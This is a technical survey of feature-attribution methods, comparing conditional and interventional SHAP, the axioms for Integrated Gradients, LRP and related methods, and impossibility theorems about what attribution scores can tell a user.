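Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, however the features affect each other in the outside world. Height and weight are linked in people, but a user can enter any pair of numbers into a model. If the user fixes some inputs and lets the others vary as they normally do, the average output is E[f(xS, XR)]. In Judea Pearl's causal theory, this is the effect of an intervention, not an observation, and computing it doesn't require knowing which features cause which. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional average, and that the interventional average they used to approximate it is the right one. They wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

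They support this with experiments on linear models, using simulated normally distributed data and smartphone measurements of human activity. For a linear model with weights wi, they take wi(xi − E[Xi]) as the correct contribution of feature i and find that interventional SHAP comes closer to it than conditional SHAP does. This is weak evidence, because for a linear model that formula is the interventional SHAP value. The experiments measure how much conditional SHAP differs from interventional SHAP, but they don't show that the difference is an error.

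Sundararajan and Najmi also raise a practical objection to estimating the conditional averages from data. When features are continuous, often no two people in a dataset share a value. If one estimates the averages directly, any single feature then identifies the person, and whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data by averaging over similar people helps, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing, which the theory doesn't specify.

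Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the single-baseline version, for which they prove a uniqueness theorem with conditions on f itself. Besides completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property, the theorem requires that a feature's units don't affect its score, and that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score doesn't fall either. The user still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as partly an advantage. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

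### The case for realistic inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, accept Lundberg and Lee's definition and try to compute it more accurately. They point out that when only some features are known, the conditional average is the prediction of the model's output that minimizes expected squared error. They therefore extend Kernel SHAP with estimates of how the missing features depend on the known ones, and warn that the original method "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model.

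"Wrong" here means far from the conditional SHAP values. In the example with f = x1, Aas and colleagues would treat 0.4 as the correct score for x2, while Janzing and colleagues would treat 0 as correct. This kind of experiment can't settle the dispute, because choosing which scores count as correct already assumes one side's position.

A better test uses simulated data, so that the correct answer is known from how the data were made. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden variable, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a good explanation of its output for an outlier should give those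 five features the five highest scores. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP creates new outliers during the calculation because it mixes features from cases with a hidden 0 and cases with a hidden 1. This is good evidence that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation. But the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data, so the test leaves out the estimation errors that conditional SHAP would have in practice.

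Frye and colleagues also show that interventional scores can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model's formula with an expression in those features. The new model gives the same output for every real person, but its interventional score for sex is zero. Frye and colleagues tested an approximate version of this on a neural network that predicts income from census data, training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex, aggregated over the dataset, was zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

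The zero is correct by Janzing and colleagues' standard, because the network no longer responds to that input. But an auditor who took the zero to mean that the predictions don't favour either sex would be badly misled.

Conditional SHAP is also connected to the target, y. Frye and colleagues prove that if a classifier's outputs match the true probabilities, its conditional value function becomes p(y | xS), the probability of the label given the known features. They tested this on survey data, predicting LSD use from ten other yes-or-no features, most of them about other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and divided the accuracy gains among the features with Shapley's formula. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP scores of a single model. So for a very good model, conditional SHAP comes close to measuring how well each feature predicts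 the target. It still doesn't satisfy the statistical association property, because a suppressor variable improves prediction once other features are known and so can get a score.

The same experiment included Tree SHAP, which is hard to class as either conditional or interventional. Kumar and colleagues call it conditional because it estimates averages from the training examples that reach each leaf of a tree, though they add that it can't assign credit to a feature that no tree uses. Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues report that the developers later changed the software to match the interventional view, so the meaning of a published "SHAP value" for a tree model may depend on the software version.

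### Problems on both sides

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Their example against the interventional version is a model with features x1, x2 and x3 = x1 · x2. Fixing x1 and x2 and drawing x3 independently almost always breaks the equation, so the model has to make predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. Those predictions are largely accidental, but they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates.

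Kumar and colleagues object to the conditional version because its scores depend on which features one includes in the explanation. Suppose we add an exact copy of x2, called x3, to the example with f = x1. x1 now has an effect of only 0.2 in any order that starts with x2 or x3. Its score falls from 0.6 to 0.47, and x2 and x3 get 0.27 each, so the two unused features together get more than the only feature the model uses. With more copies, the score of x1 would keep falling towards 0.2, even though the model stays the same. Kumar and colleagues worry especially about fairness audits, because two auditors could reach different results for the same model if only one of them includes a feature that duplicates a protected attribute.

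Chen and colleagues show a similar effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received a conditional score and the other features' scores shrank. They think this could be useful for revealing that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute its developers removed, but admit that a simple check of correlations could reveal this too.

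### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions in two applications, a loan decision and a search for genes.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time, starting from the top. If the ranking is useful, the predicted risk should fall quickly. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one, because the conditional ranking places some features near the top that are merely correlated with those that affect the model's output.

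That result was close to guaranteed because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds, the scale used to measure risk. On that scale, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. The experiment is best read as an illustration of what interventional scores are for. It also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, which won't always be possible.

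The second application uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero and tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Then they ranked all the genes by the average size of their SHAP values, once with interventional SHAP and once with conditional SHAP. Both rankings identified the 40 genes better than chance, and the conditional ranking identified more of them at each position in the list. Conditional SHAP spreads credit to correlated genes, so it could recover some that the Lasso had dropped. This test is fairer than the one on loans because the correct genes don't depend on either definition of SHAP, though a real drug response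 is unlikely to be such a simple sum.

Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that tends to spread weight across correlated features, and explained it with interventional SHAP. This recovered the true genes about as well as explaining the Lasso with conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. These results weaken the practical case for biologists to use conditional scores, at least with linear models.

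Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of score should depend on its purpose, and they recommend interventional scores for most uses. They also suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, which would remove the need to choose.

### Splitting the score

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) try to report both kinds of information. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, they consider one formula, f = x1, in two settings. In court, x1 is a previous conviction, x2 is race, and the output is the predicted risk of reoffending. A defendant should be able to see that the model doesn't use race. In hospital, x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity, and the output is the predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient would want to know about obesity, because losing weight could lower their heart rate and so their predicted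 risk.

Their solution splits each conditional SHAP value into two parts, so the defendant and the patient can each use the part they need. The first part, the direct effect, is the change in the average output from setting a feature to its known value while the distribution of the missing features stays the same. The second is the further change from updating that distribution given the feature's value. In the numerical example, the 0.6 for x1 is all direct effect, and the 0.4 for x2 comes entirely from its correlation with x1.

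The direct parts add up to only 0.6, while the prediction is 1 above the average. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that neither part satisfies local accuracy by itself. The direct part for x1 also differs from its interventional SHAP value, which is 1. So the split shows which features the model uses, but it doesn't recover the interventional SHAP values.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) similarly divides effects into direct and indirect, but it intervenes on the real-world features, so the scores depend on what causes what. If x2 causes x1 and nothing else links them, setting x2 to 1 raises the average of x1 to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. If x1 causes x2, or a third factor causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the scores are 1 and 0. This seems to fit the hospital case better than plain correlation does, because a patient gains from losing weight only if obesity actually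 raises the heart rate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring feature importance needs causal context. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive than correlations, but use correlations because the causal relations are often unknown.

### Recent choices

The disagreement continues in newer work. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the conditional version to explain systems that learn which action to take in each state of their environment. It does so because mixing features from different states can produce a state that doesn't exist, and the system's response to such a state has no clear meaning. The paper also argues that the dummy property matters less than it seems, since most trained models use every available feature to some degree. That is plausible for neural networks, but not for sparse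 models like the one for diabetes, which ignored seven of its ten features.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that practitioners have widely adopted the interventional version, which it describes as a simplification that assumes independent features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of how analysts use such scores in high-stakes settings, reports that the analysts found the variant that draws every missing feature separately the clearest. The paper suggests that explanations of the model alone may be easier to follow. But this variant also worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs, so a clear explanation can still depend on predictions for people who couldn't exist. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the value function along with the scores, since a reader can't otherwise tell whether a zero for race describes the model's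 formula or its predictions for real people.

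## Axioms for Integrated Gradients and other gradient-based methods

SHAP adds features one at a time, while Integrated Gradients changes them all together along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients needs no rule for missing features, but the user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from a list of axioms, which they also used to reject several older methods.

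### Six axioms

Each axiom is a condition on the scores for a model f, an input x and a baseline x′.

- Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ in only one feature and f gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity(b): if f doesn't depend on a feature, that feature gets a score of zero. This is the dummy property.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however each one computes that output.
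- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.

Some of these axioms look like Shapley's, but all six are conditions on f itself. Conditional SHAP can therefore satisfy the null-player axiom and still fail sensitivity(b).

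Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, rather than just to pick the top label. It makes the total score for a group of features meaningful. In a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%. Completeness also lets users check the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and if the scores don't add up to the required total, the user needs more points.

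Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness doesn't imply sensitivity(a) for every method, since a complete method could attribute the whole difference in output to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. The implication does hold for Integrated Gradients, which gives such a feature zero attribution because it multiplies each score by xi − x′i.

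### A function that levels off

The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a). For example, the output of the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. The output is 1 higher at an input of 2 than at a baseline of 0, so the only feature should receive a nonzero attribution. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero there, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input.

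Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives a score of 1, as completeness requires. LIME can fail in the same way as the gradient if all its samples land on the flat part.

### LRP's conservation rule and two equivalent networks

LRP avoids the flat-region problem by passing the output itself backwards instead of a gradient. In its basic form, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, write out, a neuron with inputs ai and weights wi gives input i the share

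wi·ai / Σj wj·aj

of its own score. The shares add up to one, so every layer has the same total as the layer above it, and the feature scores add up to the model's output. This is LRP's conservation rule. It resembles completeness, except that it divides up the whole output and not the difference from a baseline output. The two totals agree when the baseline output is zero.

Conservation fixes the total but leaves open how to split it, and LRP's split can depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

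f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks compute the same function, because the expressions inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. At the input (3, 1), both output 1, but LRP and DeepLIFT give different attributions for the two networks, using (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
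|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

The difference comes from where 1 is subtracted. In f, the final neuron receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, a sum of 2, and then subtracts 1. LRP divides the output of 1 into 3/2 for x1 and −1/2 for x2, so the subtraction halves both scores. In g, the neuron for x1 subtracts the 1, which reduces only the score of x1, from 3 to 2.

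Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but, they argue, not for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT and LRP use. Their inequality is actually an equality, because the middle terms cancel. The rule fails only when several features feed into the same calculation, as they do here.

Training could end at either f or g, depending on the random starting weights, so a user could get different explanations of identical behaviour. Sarpong and Commey note that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases (the constants added inside neurons). Gradient times input depends only on the function, so an example like this one needs a bias such as the −1.

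The network f also shows how Guided Backpropagation violates sensitivity(a). With x1 fixed above 1, the output falls steadily as x2 rises from 0 to x1 − 1. But Guided Backpropagation assigns x2 zero attribution for every input, because the signal backpropagated to ReLU(x2) is always negative and the method sets negative signals to zero.

### Integrated Gradients for a linear model

For f(x) = w1x1 + ... + wdxd + b, the derivative with respect to xi is wi at every point on the line. Its average is also wi, which gives

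IGi = (xi − x′i) wi.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), since the constant b cancels. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper prints this result with an extra factor of one half, which can't be right because the scores would then add up to only half the difference. The extra factor probably comes from a stray α inside the integral, since α averages 1/2 between 0 and 1.

In the suppressor example, f(x) = x1 − x2. For x = (3, 2) and a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 3 and the noise channel x2 a score of −2. These scores add up to the output of 1, while halving them would give 0.5. The interventional SHAP value of x2 is also −2, because both features average zero, which matches the baseline.

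### Why a straight line

Integrated Gradients is a path method. Path methods move from the baseline x′ to the input x along a chosen path and credit each feature with the changes in f that come from changing that feature. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′) for any path, so completeness is not a reason to prefer the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. The Shapley value with a single baseline is the average of the credits over n! paths, each of which changes one feature at a time.

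Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree sharply. For f = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

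None of the six axioms requires similar inputs to have similar scores. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or max functions, small changes in the input can change Integrated Gradients scores disproportionately. For f = max(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1 at the input (1, 0.99) and all of it to x2 at (0.99, 1), although the output is 1 both times. The Shapley values barely change, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

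### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight-line path in two steps. They claim first that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness, and then that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms, but both steps still have gaps.

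The claim about path methods relies on a theorem by Friedman on cost sharing in economics, where a project's cost never falls when a participant demands more and nobody pays a negative share. Neither condition need hold for a neural network, because its output can fall as a feature rises and its attribution scores can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that without these conditions, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

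A path that doubles back can give a feature a negative score even if raising that feature never lowers the function anywhere on the path. For example, let f = x1x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Suppose the path raises x1 to 1, raises x2 to 1, lowers x1 to 0, lowers x2 to 0, and then raises x1 and x2 to 1 again, in that order. Feature 1's score drops by 1 when x1 falls while x2 is at 1, and its other moves add nothing because x2 is at 0. Feature 2's score increases by 1 each time x2 rises, and its one fall adds nothing because x1 is at 0. The final scores are −1 and 2, which satisfy completeness.

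The repair is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature may get a negative score. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and this axiom are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along paths that don't double back. The theorem holds for smooth functions and extends to most cases with ReLU networks. Frye and colleagues' claim about asymmetric Shapley values needed a similar condition.

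The symmetry step fails because symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with affine scale invariance. It requires the scores to stay the same when the input, the baseline and the model are all converted to new units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Changing units can turn any baseline into (0, ..., 0) and any input that differs from it in every feature into (1, ..., 1). All features then have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so symmetry preservation requires the straight-line path.

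Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give three sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients without assuming a path at all.

- Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, then with a baseline of zero the scores are proportional to the features' values.
- Linearity, completeness, sensitivity(b) and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these compares features across models: if one model responds to feature j at least as strongly as another responds to feature i, everywhere between baseline and input, then j's score per unit of movement must be at least as large as i's. For ReLU networks, one must add non-decreasing positivity or a slightly stronger form of the condition.
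- A rule for products of powers, plus the requirement that the scores of a smooth function are the limit of the scores of its polynomial approximations.

The rule for products gives each feature a share proportional to its exponent. For x1¹⁰⁰x2 with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 100/101 of the credit to x1, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Integrated Gradients also satisfies proportionality, which the Shapley value does not. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at (1, 2), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 27 into 9 and 18, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value divides it into 10 and 17.

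These theorems are sound, but the axioms that determine which method is singled out are the ones a user has least reason to accept in advance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for dividing a return among investors than for dividing a model's output among its features. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

### The choice of baseline

All of these results hold for a given baseline, and changing the baseline can change the scores. For f = x1x2 at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of (1/2, 1/2) because both features increase together. A baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 1) because feature 1 stays constant while feature 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom, and the model, input, prediction and baseline output are the same in both cases.

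Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image. With a black baseline, however, any black pixel in the input gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to the object being classified, such as a blackbird. Averaging the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of the training images, can address this. In the example, averaging over the two baselines gives (1/4, 3/4). Lundstrom and colleagues show that most of the axioms carry over to such averages. Completeness, for instance, then requires the scores to add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

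### Shifting the inputs

Kindermans and colleagues proposed another axiom, input invariance, after an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Their first network took pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks had the same weights, gradients and output for every digit, and both were 98.3% accurate. They argued that a reliable method should explain both networks in the same way.

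The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet passed. PatternAttribution also passed, because its reference point comes from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't affect. Gradient times input and LRP failed. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros but passed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value shifted with the images.

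The researchers then added a checkerboard image to every digit instead of a constant. The lowest pixel value is a single number and can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, so Integrated Gradients now failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in its heat maps. Of the attribution methods in this test, only PatternAttribution passed. The researchers also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat to show that someone could choose in advance what a heat map would display.

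A good defence of Integrated Gradients is that the baseline should shift with the data. Zero means black when pixels run from 0 to 1, but white when they run from −1 to 0. Keeping the baseline at zero changes the question from "why this digit and not a black image?" to "why this digit and not a white one?". Affine scale invariance formalizes this idea by transforming the input, the baseline and the model together. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well leaves both the difference x − x′ and the scores unchanged.

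This reply doesn't work for gradient times input or LRP, whose reference point is fixed at zero. It also requires the user to know how developers encoded the data and what a neutral input looks like, which Kindermans and colleagues think is especially difficult for audio and text. They suggest normalizing the data, which removes constant shifts, but warn that this won't handle every transformation.

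### Faithfulness as a property of the gradient

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, judge the plain gradient very differently. They object to measuring faithfulness by how well a simple model imitates the original near the input being explained. Suppose a lender's model gives low scores to everyone from an ethnic group whose members mostly have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income could imitate the lender's model well and hide the bias. They therefore define faithfulness for a differentiable classifier C in terms of each feature's effect.

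- Local qualitative faithfulness: if a feature's score is positive, the output rises when the feature rises slightly and falls when it falls slightly. If the score is negative, the reverse holds.
- Global qualitative faithfulness: the same holds for changes of any size.
- Strong qualitative faithfulness: in addition, a score of zero means that changing the feature doesn't change the output.
- Local quantitative faithfulness: for a small change h in the input, C(x + h) = C(x) + Σ hi·si + e(h), where si is the score of feature i and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h does.

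For some models, no non-zero score can be globally faithful. For example, an anomaly detector's output may rise as a measurement moves away from zero in either direction, so no single sign is correct for that measurement's score. A score of zero would fail the strong condition because the measurement affects the output.

Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is always locally faithful in the qualitative sense and that it is the only quantitatively faithful method. The second result is true almost by definition, because the quantitative condition is the textbook definition of a derivative with si in place of the gradient. The qualitative condition is weak because it restricts only non-zero scores, so a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it.

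These definitions conflict with sensitivity(a). For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score because the output differs from the baseline output, but qualitative faithfulness requires a score of zero because small changes to x have no effect. Both scores correctly describe the function, the first over the whole distance from the baseline and the second near the input, so "faithful to the model" is ambiguous even when nobody disputes what the model computes.

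The same ambiguity affects the experiments by Potyka and colleagues. They trained logistic regressions on three datasets, treated the weights as the true effects, and measured how well each method ranked the features. LIME's average rank correlation with the weights was at least 0.97 on each dataset, while SHAP's was 0.17 on diabetes records, −0.07 on banknotes and 0.27 on breast cancer data. They conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading, but the low correlations mostly show that SHAP measures something other than the weights. At least on the log-odds scale, SHAP multiplies a weight by the feature's distance from its average, so it should give a low score to a feature with a large weight and a value near its average.

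### Which axioms mention the training data

The six axioms and the conditions that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added refer only to f, x and x′, not to the training data. Potyka and colleagues explicitly set training aside and take the classifier as given. Input invariance involves a shift of the whole dataset, but it requires only that the explanation ignore the shift. The data can still enter through the baseline if the user chooses, for example, the average input or a sample of training images. No axiom requires such a baseline, and it carries no information about the labels.

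This omission matters in the suppressor example. Suppose a second dataset has independent x1 and x2, with equal variances and means of zero, and the target is y = x1 − x2. The best model is f = x1 − x2 for both datasets. For the input (3, 2), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 3 and −2 in both cases, whether the baseline is zero or the average input. But x2 is unrelated to the target in the original data and accounts for half of the target's variance in the second dataset. A method that uses only f, x and x′ must give x2 the same score in both cases. If that score is nonzero, the method credits x2 in the original data, which Haufe and colleagues forbid. If it is zero, the method gives x2 no credit in the second dataset, where it matters as much as x1.

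## Proofs of what axiomatic methods cannot tell a user

A method can satisfy the axioms behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients and still leave a user unable to answer simple questions about the model. Suppose a lender's model rejects someone, and the method gives their income a positive score. The applicant might conclude that a higher income would have raised the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this doesn't follow. Liu and colleagues made a similar inference when they used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

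### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature while the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it", using only the scores for the current input. The user may follow any rule, including a randomized one.

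Specificity is the probability that a rule gives the correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability that it does so when the output falls. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any guess that ignores the scores, the two add up to 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The theorem states that no rule can achieve a higher total if the attribution method is complete and linear.

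An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Compare f(x) = x with a function g that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1/2, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −2, and no rule based on the score can distinguish them.

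Two functions can also get different scores despite behaving identically near the input. A function that equals x for x ≥ 1/2 but starts at −4 matches f there, yet gets a score of 5.

### What the proof needs

The theorem requires a class of possible models rich enough to include functions that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

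The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. For these models, linearity (in the form Bilodeau and colleagues use) makes each feature's score depend only on that feature's own function. Completeness then makes the score equal to the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. Changing the function outside a neighbourhood of the input can change that average, and therefore the score, while leaving the model's local behaviour the same. A model can therefore combine any local behaviour with any score.

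It follows that some rising model and some falling model have identical scores. Any rule the user applies to the scores therefore gives the answer "falls" with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which gives the bound. These models have no interactions between features, so SHAP gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, and switching to another method with the same two properties wouldn't help.

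The plain gradient does distinguish f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that users can answer such questions perfectly with it for small enough changes, while complete and linear methods can't beat guessing however small the change. Their proof for the gradient assumes that the same distance is small enough for every model, which isn't true in general, because a function can be flat at the input and turn sharply upwards just beyond it.

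They also show that failures can be common. For the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, with a = 1 and n = 2, the slope is 1, but the score is −0.75 if x averages zero and x² averages 0.75 over the baseline. The proof assumes that x averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition. The condition is needed because, with a single baseline at 0.99, the signs would almost always agree.

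### Experiments on eight datasets

Trained networks might not resemble the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether the feature was among the 20% with the largest effects.

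SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

The test of direction is good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction. The test predicted "up" whenever the score exceeded a threshold, and this rule would fail even for a linear model, where the theorem doesn't apply. In that case, interventional SHAP gives a feature the score wi(xi − E[Xi]), so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score whenever its value is below average. Dividing the score by xi − E[Xi] would recover the weight exactly. Integrated Gradients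 has the same problem with a baseline of zero, because the researchers had rescaled the tabular features to average zero. This may be why it generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many nearby inputs. For example, a user can test whether a feature affects the output by varying it at random. This works if the model's steepness is limited. The output then can't change and change back within an arbitrarily narrow range, so each query has some minimum chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If that chance is 10%, a user who runs 22 queries will detect the effect 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

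The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 queries to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity. The proof still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients when the model's steepness is limited, because the models in the proof can satisfy that limit.

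The theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues expect to have similar limits but leave to future work. It also applies only to scores at a single input. If x increases from 1 to 1.01 in the example, the score rises to 1.01 for f and falls to 0.98 for g. Comparing two explanations therefore reveals the direction, but this is just an indirect way of querying the model.

The best defence of complete methods is that they describe the total change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, not the slope at the input. By that standard, a score of 1 is correct for both f and g, but it doesn't help the applicant decide what to change.

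### Retraining on correlated features

A user may also want to know whether an explanation would stay the same if the model were retrained. Suppose features x1 and x2 are identical, and the target equals both. Training could produce either f = x1 or f = x2, which are equally accurate, but a faithful explanation would rank x1 higher for the first model and x2 higher for the second.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score. It is stable if it is the same for every trained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that scores add up. The theorem assumes the "Rashomon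 property", which says that for any two features in the same correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. A stable and complete ranking must put the same one of these features first for every model, so it is unfaithful to at least one model.

This is sound, but almost everything depends on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues claim that the assumption holds for any correlation above zero if the training procedure treats features alike. Their proof requires more, namely that swapping the features leaves the distribution of the data, including the target, unchanged. In the suppressor example, x1 = y + e and x2 = e have a correlation of about 0.71 but are not interchangeable in this way. Least squares recovers f = x1 − x2 from practically any sample, and x1 always ranks higher because it varies more. The claim also relies on two features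 almost never getting exactly equal scores, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this is informal.

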